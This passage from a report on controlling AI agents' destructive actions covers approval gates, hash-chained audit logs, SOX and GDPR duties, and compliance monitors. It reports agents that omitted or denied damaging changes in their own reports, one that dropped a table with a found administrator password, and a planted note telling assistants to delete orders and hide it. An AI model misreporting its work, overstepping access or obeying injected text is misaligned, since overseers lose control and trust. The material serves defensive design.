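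The delay also has gaps. Railway's announcement applies it only to volumes, although Abdelwahab says that all deletions now wait 48 hours. On 18 June 2026, a customer accidentally deleted a live project with Railway's command-line tool. In the thread *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), support replied that deletions through that tool or the API were immediate and permanent. The thread closed with no record of whether Railway recovered the data. Wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it, is a separate risk, and Railway's guide to Postgres backups warns that it also deletes all of the volume's backups. The retailer's soft delete should likewise cover both `DELETE` and `DROP TABLE`.

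## Keeping an audit trail that can be trusted

A month after the retailer takes `orders_archive` out of use, finance may ask why its quarterly revenue report failed. To answer, the retailer must show who proposed the change, who approved it, whether finance was notified, and what happened to the table. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's every consequential action to a person, check that the action stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

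### What to record

The table draws on the fields that Jing lists from industry guidance and the tool-call elements that Surapani and colleagues describe. It adds a copy of what the approver saw and a check of the result.

| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The agent's own account, and the model and version | Nobody can tell the agent from an engineer who shares its password |
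| Person it acts for | Whoever set the task, plus any agents that passed it on | Nobody is accountable for the task |
| Exact action | The full command, its target and its arguments | "Archive cleanup" could mean almost anything |
| Data class | For example personal data or financial records | An auditor can't find every action on customers' data |
| Policy version | The rules that the gate applied that day | A later reader judges the action by newer rules |
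| Evidence shown | A saved copy of the approval screen | Nobody can tell a careless approver from a badly informed one |
| Decision | Approved, refused or timed out, and by whom | The approval may have come from the proposer |
| Time | The time of each step, from a clock the agent can't set | The approval may have come after the action |
| Observed result | What changed, as read back from the database | "Success" may hide a change that nobody approved |

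The gate should write each audit entry when the event happens. If it waits until the end of the task, a crash halfway through leaves no record. The gate also needs to save the approval screen itself, because the row counts and backup dates on it will soon be out of date.

### The full record for the archive

Suppose finance didn't object and the executor moved the archive on Tuesday morning. The record could look like this:

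```
REQUEST 2291
Agent:           Operations agent, account svc-ops-agent, model v4.2
Acting for:      Head of operations (staff 0112)
Task:            "Disk on shop_prod is 95% full. Keep the shop
                 taking orders."
Exact action:    ALTER TABLE orders_archive
                   SET TABLESPACE holding_disk;
                 ALTER TABLE orders_archive
                   RENAME TO orders_archive_pending;
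Data class:      Customers' personal data; support for revenue
Policy version:  14 (outcome: hold for approval, notify owner)

412  Mon 09:00   PROPOSED. Agent's reason: "Frees space at once."
                 (not verified)
413  Mon 09:00   NOTICE DELIVERED to finance owner and deputy.
414  Mon 15:00   APPROVED by change board, entered by its chair
                 (staff 0417). Expires Tue 18:00.
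                 Evidence: saved screen E-2291. Legal hold: UNKNOWN.
415  Tue 09:00   WINDOW CLOSED. No objection from finance.
416  Tue 09:01   ABOUT TO RUN. Approval valid and unused.
                 2,000,000 rows. Disk 93% full.
417  Tue 09:06   RESULT. Both commands succeeded. 2,000,000 rows in
                 orders_archive_pending on holding_disk.
                 Commands changed no other table. Disk 81% full.
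```

Entry 416 has to be on disk before the executor sends the commands. Otherwise, if the system crashed just after the move, finance would be without its table and the retailer would have no record of who had moved it. If the log contains entry 416 but not 417, the outcome is unknown and somebody has to inspect the database. Jing's design includes an auditor program that checks the log on a schedule and reports such unfinished items.

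### Why the agent should not write the log

Many agents already summarize their own work, but these summaries can be missing or wrong. In the database study by Kaya and colleagues, agents using the four main models caused damage in 739 trials. In 123 of these, the agent left no report, almost always because it ran out of its 15 turns. In another 26, the agent wrote a report but failed to mention the change or denied it. Together, these make up 20.2% of the damaging trials. The 26 inaccurate reports are 4.2% of the 616 that were written.

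Both percentages are lower bounds because a script accepted any report that named the changed object, even if the rest was misleading. The team reread only the 49 reports the script flagged and found 23 of them accurate. The analysis is post hoc and covers small models, and the study set the turn limit, so a company's agent may do better, but it can still crash or run out of budget before it reports.

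Someone can also deliberately make an agent's account inaccurate. The support note that told automated assistants to delete every cancelled order also told them not to mention the deletions, so an agent that obeyed the whole note would leave them out of its own log.

Most of the written reports named what had changed, and in one trial the agent plainly reported that it had dropped a table using an administrator's password it had found. Such reports are useful leads, but Kaya and colleagues advise operators to find the damage by comparing the database before and after the agent acts, as they did to score their own trials. The retailer's executor makes the same comparison for entry 417, and the agent's words appear in the record only as its stated reason.

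The agent's account should therefore have no access to the log. The gate and the executor need an account with append-only access, which lets them add entries but not change or delete them. Jing keeps the log, the gate's code and the policy file where the agent cannot write, and stores fingerprints of the code and policy elsewhere to make later changes to either detectable.

### How a hash chain reveals edits

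An administrator who sets append-only permissions can also remove them. At the retailer, that administrator works in operations, the team that wanted the archive deleted. A hash chain includes each entry's fingerprint in the next entry, which makes edits detectable. *NovaFabric* (2026), a preprint on sealing records of agents' work, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, later applied a related append-only structure across the internet.

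In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a preprint that describes a permission system for agents, each entry's fingerprint is:

`hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n−1), n, content(n))`

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 64-character fingerprint. It is practically impossible to find a different text with the same one. For the last three entries in the archive's record, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters, the chain looks like this:

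```
No.  Previous  Content                              Own hash
415  9a07      Window closed, no objection          c3e1
416  c3e1      About to run, disk 93% full          58bd
417  58bd      Table moved, disk 81% full           f26a
```

Suppose an engineer changes 93% to 99% in entry 416 to make the move look urgent. The entry's fingerprint is now different, say `1d90`, and no longer matches the stored `58bd`. If the engineer replaces the stored fingerprint with `1d90`, entry 417 still refers to `58bd`, and a checking program reports the mismatch there. Deleting entry 416 also causes a mismatch at entry 417 and leaves a gap in the entry numbers.

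An engineer who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate entry 417 too, and the chain will then pass every check. It will also pass if the engineer deletes entry 417, because entries 415 and 416 still fit together. The retailer can detect either change only if it has stored `f26a` somewhere the engineer can't alter. *aiAuthZ* suggests a public transparency log or storage that refuses to overwrite files for a set period. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another preprint, points out that outsiders still have to trust a company that runs its log entirely by itself. The retailer could send the latest fingerprint to its external auditor every night. This reveals nothing about the entries, but it leaves up to a day in which an edit could go undetected.

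### What an intact log leaves out

A chain protects only the entries that somebody wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this by comparing two hypothetical companies with identical signed logs. At one company, the agent did only what the log contains, while at the other it also deleted a table and nobody logged the deletion. Every signature and link in the chain is valid in both logs, so nobody can tell the companies apart by checking the log alone.

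The same preprint cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents. It guarantees that nobody can alter a recorded event without detection, but it explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so some events may never reach the recorder.

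The retailer needs a second source to find missing entries. PostgreSQL can log the commands it receives, and a program outside the operations team's control can match every destructive command in that log against an "about to run" entry. A command with no match means someone or something bypassed the gate. At DataTalks.Club, the cloud provider's record of the delete request served this purpose after the event. The comparison works best if only the executor's account can run destructive commands, because then one logged under any other account is already a warning.

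An intact log is also little evidence that the approval was sensible. Entry 414 is genuine, but the board approved the move without knowing whether the lawyers had placed the archive under a legal hold. That may be acceptable for a move that an engineer can reverse, but it would not be for the permanent deletion, and the chain would look equally sound in both cases. The saved approval screen at least lets a later reader see what the board didn't know.

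### Entries lost when several programs write at once

Logs can also lose entries by accident. When Jing ran the tests one after another, the log was complete. When several programs wrote to it at the same time, entries disappeared without any error message:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 partly written entries. Jing fixed the problem by letting one program write at a time, writing each entry in a single operation, and waiting for the operating system to confirm that the entry was on disk. The fixed version lost no entries in five repetitions each with one, two, four and eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, but the retailer holds perhaps a few actions a day, so the delay hardly matters compared with losing a tenth of its approvals.

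The program that reads the log can also hide damage. Jing's program silently skipped malformed lines, so a separate check has to count them. The retailer should also number requests as they reach the gate, before anything writes to the log. If the log assigned the numbers, a lost entry might never receive one, and its loss would leave no gap in the sequence.

A growing log also slows down the gate, because the executor searches it to see whether an approval is genuine and unused. Jing estimates that a company making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries within a month or two. At that size, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end of the file cut this to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, down from 676. With an index, or one file per month with each file's chain continuing from the last, companies wouldn't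 be tempted to delete old entries for speed.

### CAVA and Agentic Redux

Two preprints propose records that an outsider can verify, but they address different weaknesses. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) deals with the problem that agents can request the same action in many forms. An agent can publish code by typing `git push origin main`, by wrapping that command in another one, or by clicking a button in a browser. A log of the raw requests would show three seemingly unrelated events, and a rule that matches only the exact text of the first would miss the other two.

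CAVA (Canonical Action Verification and Attestation) translates each request into a standard description, with fields that include the tool, the operation, the systems and target affected, the risk category, and whether the action is reversible. A fingerprint of that description identifies the action. The approval refers to this fingerprint, and a receipt adds the decision and the outcome (success, failure or partial completion). Anyone with the receipt can recalculate its fingerprint and detect a change. The design also requires the company to disclose whether the system could have blocked the action or only observed it.

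This conflicts somewhat with Jing's finding that an approval has to cover the exact content that will run. If CAVA's translation ignored `CASCADE`, one approval would cover two commands with different effects. The retailer can store both fingerprints. The executor should check the fingerprint of the exact command, and an auditor can use the standard description to find every deletion from the archive, however the agent requested it.

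*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) focuses more on decisions that never reach the log. In Sterling's Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central "meta-agent", which is an ordinary checking program and not a language model, tests the state that would result against a list of rules and accepts the change only if every rule holds. Suppose two agents share a $100,000 budget, and one proposes to spend $45,000 while the other proposes $60,000. Each proposal fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it, so the meta-agent accepts whichever comes first and refuses the other.

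Every such decision adds exactly one entry to the log, and nothing else may write there. The entry for a refusal includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves mathematically that the program always behaves this way, even if the agents propose harmful changes or the code for a particular business contains bugs. An extended version lets a human supervisor break the rules, but that decision must also go into the log.

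| | CAVA | Agentic Redux |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Nobody has altered the receipt, and the approval belongs to this action | Every decision inside the program has one entry, and no automatic change breaks a rule |
| What it assumes | CAVA receives the event and translates it correctly, and the company protects the stored receipts | The rules are right, every change goes through the meta-agent, and the surrounding software reports outside events correctly |
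| Evidence | A benchmark of 96 scenarios in 384 variants | A proof, and working code for medical billing and the disclosure of security flaws |

CAVA's perfect score of 1.0 on all nine measures in its benchmark is weak evidence. Wang, who works for the company behind the related commercial product, wrote the scenarios and compared CAVA with two very simple rules. Neither rule had receipts, so both necessarily scored zero for detecting altered ones. Wang treats the scores as a check on these cases, not a general result, and concedes that an unfamiliar script can hide its effects. The company also withholds the translation software it uses in production.

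Sterling's proofs cover only a model of the program. The retailer's table is in PostgreSQL, where an administrator can drop it without going through the meta-agent. The same administrator could edit the log file, because the proofs cover what the program writes, not who else can open the file. Sterling discloses that a language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs. Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions and now considers the proofs sound, but they need an independent check.

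Neither design covers everything the retailer needs to record. Sterling's formal definition of an entry includes an identifier, a time, the outcome, the action and any broken rule, but no separate field for the person behind the task, the approver's evidence or the observed result. CAVA's receipts include outcomes, but CAVA can't guarantee that every action produces a receipt. I would borrow Sterling's requirement of one entry for every decision, including refusals, and Wang's requirement to record the outcome. The retailer would still need the hash chain and the comparison with the database's own log.

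### Personal data in the log

An audit trail can accumulate personal data. It contains approvers' names or staff numbers, and the logged commands can contain customers' details, for example `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email = '...'`. If the retailer deletes a customer's record at her request but keeps that command for years, it still holds her email address, and nobody is allowed to edit the trail to remove it.

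The simplest protection is to record less. For the archive, the log needs only the row count (2,000,000) and the data class, not sample orders. Wang recommends keeping as little of the raw requests as possible, partly because a detailed log of an agent's work can be used to monitor the staff who use the agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the details of every event by default and lets the company reveal events individually, so an auditor could read the archive's record without seeing the rest of the log.

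Some details must be kept for a set period and then deleted, and the legal retention periods differ between financial records and personal data. Deleting whole entries would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the encrypted details beside each entry and calculating the chain from their fingerprints. When the retention period ends, a program clears the encrypted details, marks the entry as redacted, and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The chain still passes its checks, and the decision and its outcome remain visible.

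Anyone who suspects that an entry contained a particular email address can still check by calculating that address's fingerprint and comparing it with the one that remains. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the details before calculating the fingerprint, and erasing that value when it erases the details. Old backups of the log also still contain the encrypted details. If each entry has its own encryption key, stored outside those backups, the retailer can make every copy of that entry's details unreadable by destroying the key.

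## What SOX and GDPR require of an agent's permissions

SOX and the GDPR both apply to `orders_archive`. SOX protects investors from false financial statements, which is a reason to keep old orders, but the GDPR protects the people whose data a company holds, which is often a reason to delete those orders. Neither law mentions AI agents, so a company has to work out what each one means for an agent's permissions, and an auditor or regulator may later disagree.

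### What SOX requires of management

Congress passed SOX in July 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The law applies to companies that file reports with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so we assume that the retailer's shares are listed in New York. Section 302 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002) covers executives' responsibility for financial reports, and section 404 covers internal controls.

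Section 404 matters more for an agent. Its first part, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires every annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and to assess whether those controls were effective at the end of the year. The company's outside auditor must also report on that assessment. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262* summarizes the exemptions for emerging growth companies and companies below certain size categories.

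An internal control is a procedure designed to reasonably ensure that a company follows its own policies. The PCAOB, which SOX created to oversee auditors, explains in *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* that section 404 covers only the controls that affect financial reporting. Section 404 therefore has little relevance to an agent that can only restart a test server, but considerable relevance to one that can delete the records supporting reported revenue.

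Auditors follow PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which defines a "material weakness" as a fault in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts going unnoticed. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its controls effective, even if its accounts are correct. The retailer therefore has a deficiency before the agent deletes anything if the agent's account can drop the table and no other control would catch the loss. Whether it is a material weakness depends on how much revenue the archive supports and whether finance has the same information elsewhere.

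The auditor starts with the financial statements and works down to the systems behind them. The auditor does not need to test controls whose failure could not cause a material error. The retailer can save work by listing the tables that feed the accounts and applying its strictest controls to those tables.

### The IT controls behind the accounts

Auditors also test IT general controls, which keep the systems that produce the financial figures reliable. *Process Elements*, documentation from the software vendor TIBCO, divides these controls into four groups. The questions in the table are interpretations of how these groups apply to an agent.

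| Group | What an auditor might ask |
|---|---|
| Access to programs and data | Which accounts can the agent use, and who approved each permission? |
| Program changes | Who approved the last change to the database, the gate's rules or the model version? |
| Computer operations | Has anyone restored a backup, and who investigates failed jobs? |
| Program development | Who tested the agent before it was connected to production? |

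A new model version belongs in this table because it can change what the agent proposes even if the company's own software stays the same. The PCAOB's amendments to its audit evidence rules put more emphasis on controls over information technology (Federal Register, 2024). They would apply to fiscal years from 15 December 2025, subject to SEC approval.

SOX requires effective controls but lets management choose them, so a change board is optional. If the retailer's written policy requires the board to approve every deletion from finance's tables, the auditor can sample deletions and check that each was approved. An agent that deletes a table without approval has then broken the company's own control, and the auditor can report it. A smaller company could have two named managers approve deletions instead, since less complex companies may meet the same objectives differently under AS 2201.

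The standard also requires auditors to consider controls over management override, which means managers bypassing the normal rules. The emergency route in the retailer's gate is an obvious place to look for this, so every use needs a reason and a later review. The standard lets auditors rely on checks by the company's own staff, but not by people with little objectivity, however competent they are. A monthly review of the agent's deletions by internal audit would therefore be worth more than one by the operations team.

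SOX's record-keeping rules are narrower than many companies assume. Section 802 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a federal investigation. It also requires auditors to keep their working papers for five years, which an SEC rule extends to seven. It sets no general retention period for a retailer's old orders. Tax and commercial law, contracts and legal holds determine how long those must be kept, so "keep for seven years because of SOX" is not a safe rule for the gate.

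### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to the retailer because it sells to customers in the European Union. Article 5 limits a company to the personal data it needs for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The operations agent needs disk metrics and table sizes, so its account should not be able to read customers' names. Safin and Balta (2026), in the preprint *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, recommend designing limits on what an agent can reach together with rules that reserve decisions for people, because an agent that acts with less supervision leaves people fewer chances to correct it.

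Article 5 also forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than necessary, so finance cannot keep the whole archive forever in case an auditor asks for it. If some of the orders are past their retention period, the agent's proposal to delete data was partly right.

Accountability means the company must be able to demonstrate its compliance. Article 30 also requires a written record of what personal data the company processes, why, and who receives it. Connecting an agent to a new tool can make that record wrong. The preprint *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) argues that compliance starts with an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The retailer already listed the actions when it chose which to gate, so it mainly has to add the affected people.

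Under the GDPR, a processor is an outside party that handles personal data on a company's behalf. The company that hosts an agent's model can be a processor, but the agent can't, because it is software. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on documented instructions. If the agent sends customers' orders to a hosted model, the retailer needs such a contract, and extra safeguards may apply if the servers are outside Europe. Sending only table sizes would avoid most of these requirements.

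Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing credit. Exceptions exist for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, but in most of these cases the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Adding a person who simply follows the machine may not be enough to avoid the restriction. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's highest court applied Article 22 to a credit score because lenders drew strongly on it. Closing a customer's account for suspected fraud could also be a decision covered by Article 22, while dropping a table is not a decision about a person.

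### When a deletion is a data breach

The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes the accidental destruction or loss of personal data. If the agent drops `orders_archive` by mistake, the retailer may have had a breach even if no outsider saw the orders. Article 32 requires security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore data promptly and regular tests of the safeguards. If nobody has tried to restore a backup, it is weak evidence that the retailer meets either requirement.

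Article 33 gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the agent drops the table on Tuesday and finance discovers the loss at 10:00 the following Monday, the retailer has until 10:00 on Thursday. It must document the breach even if it decides the risk is too low to report.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. This was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which Nannini and colleagues still described as a proposal in April 2026. The part on AI became law in July 2026. That law's title, which Guda and colleagues cite, lists amendments to the AI Act and the regulations on aviation and machinery, but not to the GDPR. The retailer should therefore plan for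 72 hours unless its lawyers confirm that the GDPR changes have also passed.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no legal category for agents. Its strictest duties depend on what a system is used for, so an agent that assessed customers' creditworthiness would be high-risk, but one that manages a retailer's disks probably is not. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

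Under the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12) and to let people oversee and stop them (Article 14). A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26). These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts. The original date for the listed uses was August 2026.

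### From legal duty to permission

The first column of this table summarizes the law. In the other columns, (L) marks an entry from the law itself and (I) marks an interpretation, which another company could reasonably replace with a different one.

| Legal duty | Control | Permission or gate on the agent | Evidence for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOX 404: maintain and assess controls over financial reporting | Approval of changes to finance's data (I) | Hold `DROP TABLE` and `DELETE` for the change board (I) | Approvals matched with the database's own log (I) |
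| SOX 404: the same duty, applied to access | Regular review of permissions (I) | A separate account with no right to delete the archive (I) | List of permissions with a reason for each (I) |
| SOX 802: do not destroy records to obstruct an investigation | Register of legal holds (I) | Refuse if the data is on hold or the register is unavailable (I) | The register and the refusals (I) |
| GDPR 5: process only necessary data | Limit data to the purpose (L) | Let the operations agent read table sizes but not orders (I) | Permissions and a sample of model inputs (I) |
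| GDPR 5 and 30: demonstrate compliance and record processing | Written record of processing (L) | Connect no new tool until the record includes it (I) | The current record (L) |
| GDPR 17: erase data on request in certain cases | Check for exemptions (I) | Let the agent draft the deletion and a person approve it (I) | Request, decision and reasons (I) |
| GDPR 22: limits on purely automated decisions | Human intervention in most permitted cases (L) | Hold credit refusals for someone who can change them (I) | Reviewers' reasons and how often they disagreed (I) |
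| GDPR 28: bind processors | Contract with the model's host (L) | Block customer data to hosts without a contract (I) | The contract (L) |
| GDPR 32: security suited to the risk | Ability to restore data, where appropriate (L) | Keep backups where the agent can't delete them (I) | Results of a restore test (I) |
| GDPR 33: report certain breaches within 72 hours | Written breach record (L) | Alert the privacy team to any unapproved deletion (I) | Times of discovery and notification (I) |
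| AI Act 26: supervise high-risk systems and keep their logs | Six months' retention or more (L) | Give the agent no right to delete logs (I) | Logs and the names of the overseers (I) |

Every entry in the third column is an interpretation. A vendor who claims that the GDPR or SOX "requires" a particular approval gate is describing one way to comply.

### A customer asks for erasure

Suppose a customer in Munich asks the retailer to erase her data. She bought a lamp from its German subsidiary in March 2021, and her order is one of the 2 million in the archive. An agent that handles customer requests finds the order and proposes:

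`DELETE FROM orders_archive WHERE customer_id = 48213;`

Article 17 gives her a right to erasure in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right does not apply where the company needs the data to meet a legal obligation under EU or member state law. SOX is an American law, so needing the data for a SOX audit doesn't qualify for this exemption.

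The retailer needs a European rule, and German law provides one. It requires businesses to keep invoices and similar accounting records for eight years, counted from the end of the calendar year, so the subsidiary must keep her invoice until the end of 2029.

If no such rule existed, the retailer could argue that it still needed the record to support its accounts and that this interest outweighed hers. A lawyer would have to assess that argument, and a regulator could reject it. Article 17 also exempts data needed for legal claims, which would help the retailer if she were disputing the payment.

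The exemption covers only what the German rule requires. Assume that the invoices are in a separate store and that the revenue reports use only amounts and dates:

| Data about the customer | Reason to keep it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with name, address, item, amount and tax | German retention law | Keep until the end of 2029, for accounting only |
| Amount and date in `orders_archive` | Revenue reports | Keep without her contact details |
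| Name, address, phone number and delivery note in `orders_archive` | None, because the invoice has what the law requires | Erase |
| Marketing profile and wish list | None | Erase |

For the archive, the command becomes:

```
UPDATE orders_archive
SET name = NULL, address = NULL, phone = NULL, delivery_note = NULL
WHERE customer_id = 48213;
```

The reports still work, and finance can confirm that total revenue is unchanged. The row remains personal data because the customer number links it to the invoice. The retailer has to restrict access to the row and the invoice, and remove the link when the invoice expires. If the archive held the only copy of the invoice, her name and address would have to stay there too.

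Legally, the retailer decides which records to keep and which to erase. Finance knows which records support the accounts, and the lawyers know the retention rules. The data protection officer, if there is one, advises. The retailer should name one manager to make the final decision; otherwise finance may keep everything and the privacy team may erase everything. The agent can collect the records and draft a list of which to keep. Safin and Balta distinguish a pending record that a person can still amend from a committed change that is hard to undo, and the agent should stop at the pending record.

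The retailer has one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests if it tells her about the delay within the first month. If it keeps the invoice, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. The response deadline conflicts with the retailer's usual rule that data stays in place if finance doesn't reply, so for an erasure request, the gate should refer the question to the finance director if finance hasn't replied within a few days. The seven-day recovery period also counts toward the deadline. Restoring an old backup would bring her phone number back, so the retailer needs a list of customer numbers to erase again after any restore.

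### How much a program can check

Some of these rules are precise enough for a program to enforce. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026, preprint) presents C-Trace, a monitor that checks each step an agent takes against everything that happened earlier in the conversation. The main example is a shopping agent that answers questions about orders, issues refunds and can send marketing emails. The company first declares the agent's purposes and the data each one needs, such as an email address and an order number for support.

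C-Trace then labels each step with the kinds of data it uses and its purposes, and applies four predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false:

```
consent:       if step i uses data for purpose p, then p needs no consent
               or the customer consented to p before step i
purpose:       every purpose of step i is on the declared list
minimisation:  data(i) ⊆ needed(purposes(i)), for every tool call i
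erasure:       if customer s requests erasure at step i,
               no later step j discloses s
```

If a predicate is false, the monitor either blocks the step or removes the unnecessary data and checks again. For example, if a customer writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," the monitor still blocks the marketing email, because it accepts consent only from the shop's own consent form or register. A filter that checks each message in isolation cannot determine whether the customer consented earlier.

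The team tested the shopping agent and three others, for an airline, a clinic and a bank, with 400 attack dialogues each. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model, and set it up not to refuse requests so that the results would measure only the monitor. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the shopping agent. Its last column counts only attacks that had succeeded without a monitor. Presidio is Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data in single messages.

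| Rule attacked | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace, perfect labels | C-Trace, 10% of data labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 100% | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| Purpose | 59% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimisation | 90% | 15% | 0% | 3% |
| Erasure | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2% |

The zeros are unsurprising because the tests used perfect labels, and a program that applies a rule correctly will then catch every breach of it. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that this tests only the logic. With 10% of labels missing, up to 12% of attacks succeeded across the four agents, and with half missing, up to 60% did. When the team instead added wrong labels at a rate of 10%, the monitor blocked 16% of the shopping agent's harmless requests. A company that wants to use such a monitor should put most of its effort into recognizing personal data correctly.

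The predicates are also only one interpretation of the law. The team used a separate model to check 251 violations against the text of the GDPR. Its results matched the team's own test in 88% of all cases but only 71% of those about consent. The GDPR allows processing on several grounds besides consent, such as fulfilling a contract, so a company has to specify for the monitor which ground applies to each purpose.

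In the Munich case, the erasure predicate would check that the agent doesn't mention the customer again, but not that anyone deleted her phone number. It would also block finance's lawful use of her invoice unless the retailer added an exception. Kahani and colleagues suggest exceptions for legal obligations, audit, fraud prevention and security, but Article 17 lists only the first of these. Someone who knows the law has to write the exceptions. The monitor also doesn't cover breach notification or records of processing, which depend on what the company does outside the conversation.

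*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, the data involved and a condition, and sets the result to "allow", "deny" or "require escalation". The file also specifies what to log, how long to keep the logs and which standards each part is meant to satisfy. Compliance staff write the file and engineers connect it to the agent, so engineers don't have to interpret the law. The preprint gives worked examples but doesn't report any measured test.

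In the preprint's example, a bank's payments agent may pay up to 2,000 to a known recipient if the identity, risk and sanctions checks are all clear. A payment of 1,000 or more to a new recipient goes to a person, and a failed identity check blocks any payment. The three rules shown don't cover a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known recipient or one of 500 to a new recipient, though the full card may have other rules that do. If not, the gate should send both payments to a person, as the retailer does with unlisted actions.

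A validator checks each card for missing fields, impossible dates and similar mistakes, but it can't check whether the rules satisfy the law. The bank's card keeps logs for 90 days, which passes validation because it is longer than the 14 days between reviews. If the agent were high-risk under the AI Act, 90 days would be too short. For destructive actions, the gate should enforce the card, although Mavračić wants agents to read and enforce their own cards.

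### One lender's experience

Guda and colleagues describe a company that used agents in a regulated process, checking the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product in the United States. Before, staff and simple rules handled about 100 cases a day, and each case typically took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before. The figures are self-reported in a preprint, and the company's records are confidential.

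The first problem was that the agents had broad service accounts, because the company's account management system was designed for human employees with job descriptions. No agent misused its account, but a routine access review found permissions that no role justified, and this counted as a control failure by itself. The retailer could expect a similar finding if its agent kept an administrator's password.

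The team settled on five rules:

- Every step carries the same case number.
- An agent can use only the tools its task allows.
- It applies only the current, approved policy.
- No raw documents or personal details reach the model.
- An auditor can reconstruct the whole decision from the case number.

A mathematical proof shows that a program can check from the log whether the five rules were followed. The proof assumes that every tool call passes through the gate, that the log is complete and unaltered, and that the permissions and policies are correct. The program would not detect a wrong decision that followed all five rules.

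Adding the case number was expensive because the team had to change and retest every existing tool. About one in nine applicants could not use the automated process because it required both a working phone number and a working email address. The company decided that a separate route for them would cost too much, so they would have no way to get approved even if the logs were complete.

In the most instructive failure, the agents kept demanding an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores after the compliance team had dropped it, because the new policy was still waiting for a person to approve it for the agents' use. Internal audit noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues now suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval.

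The retailer could make the same mistake with the Munich invoice. Until 2025, the German retention period for such records was ten years. A gate that still used the old figure would keep the invoice two years too long, and every automated check would pass.

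## Testing the controls in a simulated company

The retailer has designs for a gate, an approval request, a notice and a log, but has not yet seen them work together. It can first try them in a simulated company, where the testers know the right outcome of every request and a mistake destroys only invented data.

### What a simulated company contains

A simulated company has mock versions of the systems an agent would use, roles with different permissions, and written policies. It also has a checker, a program that compares the final state of the databases with the correct state.

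*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EntCollabBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) that has all of these parts. Eleven agents work in six departments and share eight mock systems, including IT tickets, personnel files, customer service and email. The policies come from 60 pages of the software company GitLab's public handbook and eleven articles of the GDPR.

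Each of the 300 tasks begins with fresh databases. For tasks that change records, the test program copies the starting state, gives one agent an instruction, lets the agents pass work to each other, and then compares the databases with that copy. The comparison reveals when an agent reports updating a ticket but hasn't. It also reveals when an agent creates a new record because it could not find the one it was supposed to update, a mistake the team saw in several models. Three language models then vote on whether each agent did its part. The team also tested these three models as agents, so the scoring is less independent than it would be with a fixed program.

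A checker that looks only at the final state can miss a breach of procedure. If the executor moved `orders_archive` an hour before finance's time to object ran out, the database would look the same as after a correct run. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the sequence of tool calls. In one of its examples, a purchasing manual tells staff to take equipment from the warehouse if it is in stock. The requested monitor is in stock, so a run fails if the agent creates a purchase order.

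A realistic simulation also needs to include the changes that a company's software makes automatically. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a test copy of ServiceNow, a commercial system for managing tickets and equipment, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one case, an agent assigns another piece of equipment to someone who already has several. One workflow then lowers that person's security clearance, and a second removes equipment that requires a higher clearance than the person now has, but the agent sees only that its own call succeeded.

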